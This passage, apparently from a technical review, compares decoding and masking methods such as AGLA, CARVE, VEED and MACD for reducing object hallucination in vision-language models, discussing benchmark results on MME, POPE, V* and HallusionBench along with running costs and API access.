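where z_mask(y) is the token's logit given the masked image and z_vis(y) is its logit according to the logit lens on the most attended patch. Like AGLA, VEED adds two sets of scores, but one of them comes from a single patch. The idea is that this patch often contains a real object that the model would have named if the context had not pushed it towards another word.

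Using both remedies together lowered LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR score from 49.8% with greedy decoding to 26.8%. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while the share of annotated objects mentioned stayed at 51%, so the drop was not just the result of the model describing less. AGLA, by comparison, had a higher hallucination rate than greedy decoding when Fazli and colleagues ran it on AMBER with the same model.

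The advantage over other methods is smaller. PAI, which amplifies attention to the image and subtracts the scores the model gives without an image, lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score to 29.8%. On the newer Qwen2-VL, the scores were 31.4% with greedy decoding, 24.7% with PAI and 24.0% with HARM and VEED. PAI does not mask the image, so most of the improvement was possible without masking.

### AGLA's results by task

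An and colleagues also tested AGLA on all ten perception tasks in MME, where the maximum score for each task is 200.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5, sampling | LLaVA-1.5, AGLA | InstructBLIP, sampling | InstructBLIP, AGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 175.7 | 195.0 | 161.7 | 180.0 |
| Count | 124.7 | 153.9 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Position | 114.0 | 129.4 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Color | 151.0 | 161.7 | 114.4 | 119.4 |
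| Posters | 127.8 | 137.1 | 120.4 | 130.4 |
| Celebrities | 113.6 | 127.0 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
| Scenes | 148.3 | 157.4 | 143.0 | 150.6 |
| Landmarks | 130.0 | 160.1 | 131.7 | 135.8 |
| Artworks | 102.2 | 116.1 | 96.9 | 97.5 |
| Reading text | 92.0 | 135.0 | 80.8 | 70.0 |
| Total | 1,279.2 | 1,472.7 | 1,069.4 | 1,109.1 |

Masking part of the image should harm some of these tasks more than others. The model can read a sign from the sign alone, but to count people it must see all of them, and masking may remove a small figure at the edge of the photograph if its saliency is low. For a question about the relative position of two objects, the model must see both. AGLA has an advantage here over methods that crop the image, because whatever it keeps stays in the same place. Scene questions, such as whether a photograph shows a kitchen, depend on evidence from all over the image. Full descriptions are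 the extreme case, since every part of the image is relevant.

LLaVA-1.5's scores fit this only loosely. They rose most on reading text, by 43 points, and least on scenes, by 9. But they rose by 29 points on counting, more than on color or posters, even though a mask should make counting riskier.

Greedy decoding alone might match AGLA's whole improvement over random sampling. Yin and colleagues reported a total of 1,475 for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on MME's perception tasks, almost the same as AGLA's 1,473. The two teams may have used different prompts, so the match could be partly a coincidence. Without a greedy score for each task, the differences in improvement between tasks may only show where random sampling lowers scores most.

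The mask is unlikely to have caused InstructBLIP's fall in text reading by hiding the words, because An and colleagues set α to 0.1 for this model on MME, which gives the masked image only one eleventh of the total weight. The masked image could reverse an answer only if its margin for the other answer were more than ten times the original image's margin. The task also has just 40 questions, so a change in two answers could account for the drop.

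A more likely cause is that InstructBLIP tends to give the same answer to both questions about an image. On MME, random guessing scores 75 on average and always answering Yes scores 50. InstructBLIP scores below 75 for counting and position, and not far above it for reading text. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 70% whatever the question. With sampling, it would score 71 on average because it would sometimes get both answers right by luck. With greedy decoding, it would always answer Yes and score 50. AGLA makes sampling favor the more probable answer more strongly, so it can lower such a model's score even if the mask has no effect. OPERA, which uses neither a mask nor random sampling, lowered InstructBLIP's text-reading score even further, to 65.

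### Small details in cluttered images

There is better evidence that masking helps when the answer depends on a small detail. CARVE, a method from Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, hides much more of the image than AGLA and answers from the result alone. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and record how much attention each image token i receives, A_Q(i).
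2. Run it again with the instruction "Write a general description of the image" and record the attention A_G(i).
3. Compute A_Q(i) / (A_G(i) + λ), with λ set to 0.05, and combine the results over several layers and output tokens.
4. Keep the highest-scoring fraction p of the pixels, and of these only the few connected regions with the highest totals.
5. Mask everything else, crop and enlarge what remains, and have the model answer the question from this new image.

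The division removes attention that the model would give to a part of the image regardless of the question. Zhang and colleagues did much the same in their analysis. CARVE contrasts two attention maps rather than two sets of logits, so it isn't a form of contrastive decoding.

The table shows accuracy before and after CARVE for the 7-billion-parameter versions of two models. V* has 191 questions about small targets in cluttered scenes, and TextVQA has questions about text in photographs.

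| Model | POPE | V* | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.6% → 89.0% | 38.7% → 66.5% | 47.8% → 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.0% → 89.7% | 50.8% → 59.7% | 75.0% → 81.9% |

Both CARVE and the baseline use greedy decoding, so these gains can't come from less random sampling. They are much larger than AGLA's gains over greedy decoding. CARVE also raised Qwen2.5-VL's share of exactly correct answers on scanned documents from 54.3% to 63.0%. On science questions that depend more on knowledge, accuracy rose only from 81.2% to 82.5%.

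Unlike AGLA, however, CARVE enlarges the relevant part of the image. Ge and colleagues compared CARVE with ViCrop, Zhang and colleagues' cropping method, which enlarges the relevant area without masking individual pixels. On TextVQA, the best version of ViCrop raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8% to 56.1%, about 80% of CARVE's gain. The remaining two points of CARVE's gain are only a rough estimate of what masking adds, because the two methods choose regions differently. Enlargement probably also explains much of the large gain on V*, where every target is small.

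On 1,000 TextVQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL was most accurate when CARVE kept between 20% and 60% of the pixels, in two or three regions. AGLA never removes more than half of the image. The best amount of masking varies between photographs. In one street scene, the model missed a Bridgestone sign in the full image but read it correctly at a threshold of 0.3, where 1 means no masking. In a picture of several decorated mugs, it gave the right answer at 0.2. A user who doesn't know the answer can't directly tell which threshold is right.

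Masking may help most with cluttered photographs. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention was more spread out in images with many edges and colors. The model's accuracy was about 76% when its attention was most concentrated and about 65% when it was most spread out. This is only a correlation, and cluttered photographs may be harder for other reasons, such as smaller objects.

CARVE also spoils some answers. On V*, it corrected 71 of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers but spoiled 18 of the 74 that had been right. For Qwen2.5-VL, it corrected 30 and spoiled 13 of the 97 that had been right. AGLA also uses the original image, which could prevent some of these losses, especially when the model was initially confident.

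CARVE failed on a question about which of two marked points was closer to the camera. It correctly kept both points but removed the ground between them, which showed how far away each one was. Ge and colleagues say that in such cases CARVE can fall back to the ordinary model by keeping the whole image. To do that, someone has to recognize this kind of question in advance and change the setting.

### Reasoning models

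*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (Lu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested AGLA on five benchmarks, using three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. MathVista and MathVision contain mathematical problems with images. HallusionBench, the only one of the five designed to measure hallucination, has 1,129 questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and other figures. MMStar and SEED-Bench are more general multiple-choice tests. The table gives accuracy without and with AGLA.

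| Benchmark | Kimi-VL | Ocean-R1 | R1-Onevision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.5% → 67.3% | 54.6% → 57.5% | 59.9% → 60.2% |
| MathVision | 56.2% → 58.9% | 20.1% → 23.7% | 33.5% → 37.0% |
| HallusionBench | 64.8% → 61.4% | 49.4% → 45.2% | 58.3% → 55.7% |
| MMStar | 59.8% → 63.8% | 45.2% → 48.5% | 56.3% → 54.5% |
| SEED-Bench | 66.3% → 69.3% | 59.8% → 63.0% | 68.5% → 68.1% |

AGLA lowered all three models' scores on HallusionBench by 2.6 to 4.2 points, while VCD raised them by about one point. The mask may have lowered scores by hiding necessary context. An illusion about the lengths of two lines depends on seeing both lines and their surroundings, and a bar in a chart is hard to interpret without the axis. BLIP-ITM, which learned from captioned images, may also produce poor saliency maps for figures like these.

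But mathematical diagrams should cause the same problems, and AGLA improved all three models on both mathematical tests. It might have done so by making sampling more decisive, because a reasoning model writes a long text before its answer, and one badly sampled word can lead to a mistake. Lu and colleagues report a spread for each score, which suggests that the outputs varied between runs. They don't compare AGLA with greedy decoding, so the mathematical gains are weak evidence that the masked image helps.

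The running times raise a further doubt. On HallusionBench, a batch took 101 seconds with the original models' ordinary decoding, 170 with VCD and 123 with AGLA. AGLA runs the model twice, as VCD does, and also runs a matching model, so it should take longer than VCD for answers of the same length. The models may have written shorter chains of reasoning with AGLA, or this version of AGLA may have differed from the original.

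No mask can fix some of the errors that reasoning models make. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the image shows a speech urging "General Secretary Brezhnev" to tear down a wall, and the question is whether the text is addressed to Gorbachev. The model read Brezhnev's name correctly but then reasoned its way to the answer Yes, apparently because the famous speech was addressed to Gorbachev. Hiding the rest of the image would not correct this error.

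Lu and colleagues inspected 200 hallucinations by hand and attributed about 16% to perception, 20% to reasoning and 10% to both. More than half evidently fitted neither category. If these proportions are typical, a better view of the image would directly address only about a quarter of the errors.

### Newer models and video

Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra reasoning training, so the results above give some idea of how AGLA works on that family. They don't show how it would work on the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL, which writes shorter answers. An and colleagues leave video and larger models, such as the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, to future work.

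CARVE, which finds and enlarges the relevant part of an image, still helped more recent models read text in photographs. With the same settings for every model, TextVQA accuracy rose from 81.8% to 86.7% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 58.9% to 60.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The small gain for Gemma suggests that the benefit depends on the model.

For video, *MACD* (Xiao and Zhou, 2026) masks objects and subtracts the resulting scores. It uses a detector to find objects and follow them from frame to frame, and gives each object a mask with an adjustable strength. It then measures how well the model can predict the words of the user's question from the masked video, and uses gradients to strengthen the masks that make this prediction harder. For "What is the beluga doing to the child?", the strongest masks should fall on the whale and the child. MACD can also mask whole frames. Once the masks are set, it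 applies VCD's formula and filter.

Xiao and Zhou use the question rather than the answer because the model's draft answer may already contain a hallucination. This is sensible, but vision-language models usually learn to predict answers rather than users' questions, so the gradients may be a noisy guide to what matters. Absent objects are also a problem, as they are in Contrastive Region Guidance, because the detector has nothing to mask.

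They tested six models, including Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-8B, on four video benchmarks. They report less hallucination with equal or better accuracy. Gains were especially strong for objects that are small, partly hidden or often seen together, where random noise is least likely to remove the right evidence. The results support careful masking when the masked view's scores are subtracted, but they don't show whether adding those scores, as AGLA does, would work on video.

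### Running time

An and colleagues measured the time per POPE question with LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Seconds per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.56 | 83.16% |
| AGLA with a small matching model | 0.63 | 84.11% |
| AGLA | 0.69 | 84.58% |
| OPERA | 1.64 | 83.55% |

AGLA takes 0.13 seconds longer than VCD, presumably because it runs the matching model and computes its gradients. This difference matters less for captions, because AGLA computes the mask only once but runs the vision-language model a second time for every token. *MHSA* (2026) reports that such methods require about twice as much computation as ordinary decoding. Processing both images in parallel can save time, but it doesn't reduce the computation, and the model needs memory for two sets of image tokens.

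CARVE and HARM require more computation. CARVE runs the model three times, which raised the computing time per chart question from 415 to 1,286 milliseconds on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. If a user asks several questions about the same image, CARVE can reuse the attention map from the general description. HARM generates a complete description, checks the objects, and then generates a second description. VEED adds a third where necessary.

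AGLA could avoid much of its extra computation without changing its output. When the filter leaves only one answer to a yes/no question, AGLA doesn't need to compute a mask or run the model again. This applies to most of LLaVA-1.5's Yes answers on POPE. The same shortcut works in captions wherever only one token passes the filter, but the model must still process the skipped tokens with the masked image before it can use that image again.

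Other methods avoid a second run by changing the model's attention directly. Lu and colleagues amplify the output of selected attention heads, some of which attend mainly to the image and others mainly to the text. This increased running time by 0% to 5% and raised accuracy on HallusionBench by 2.5 to 4.2 points, whereas AGLA lowered it. But they chose which layers to change partly based on results from the same benchmarks, and accuracy varied by 27.4% between the best and worst choices, so the comparison favors their method. *MHSA* instead trains a small network, guided by a hallucination detector, to correct the attention for each input. The vision-language model itself stays unchanged, but unlike AGLA, the method requires training.

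### Access to the model

AGLA needs the model's scores for individual tokens, but many commercial APIs return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. A few probabilities can be enough for a yes/no question. The user can send the original and masked images in separate requests and combine the log-probabilities of Yes and No, provided both answers appear in both lists. A caption would take two requests per token, and the API would have to let the user supply the beginning of the model's answer.

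If the service returns only text, the user can still send the masked image alone. AGLA's mask is easier to use this way than those of CARVE and HARM because it comes from BLIP-ITM, which anyone can run separately. The other two methods need the internal attention of the model that answers. But without the original image's scores, AGLA loses some of its accuracy.
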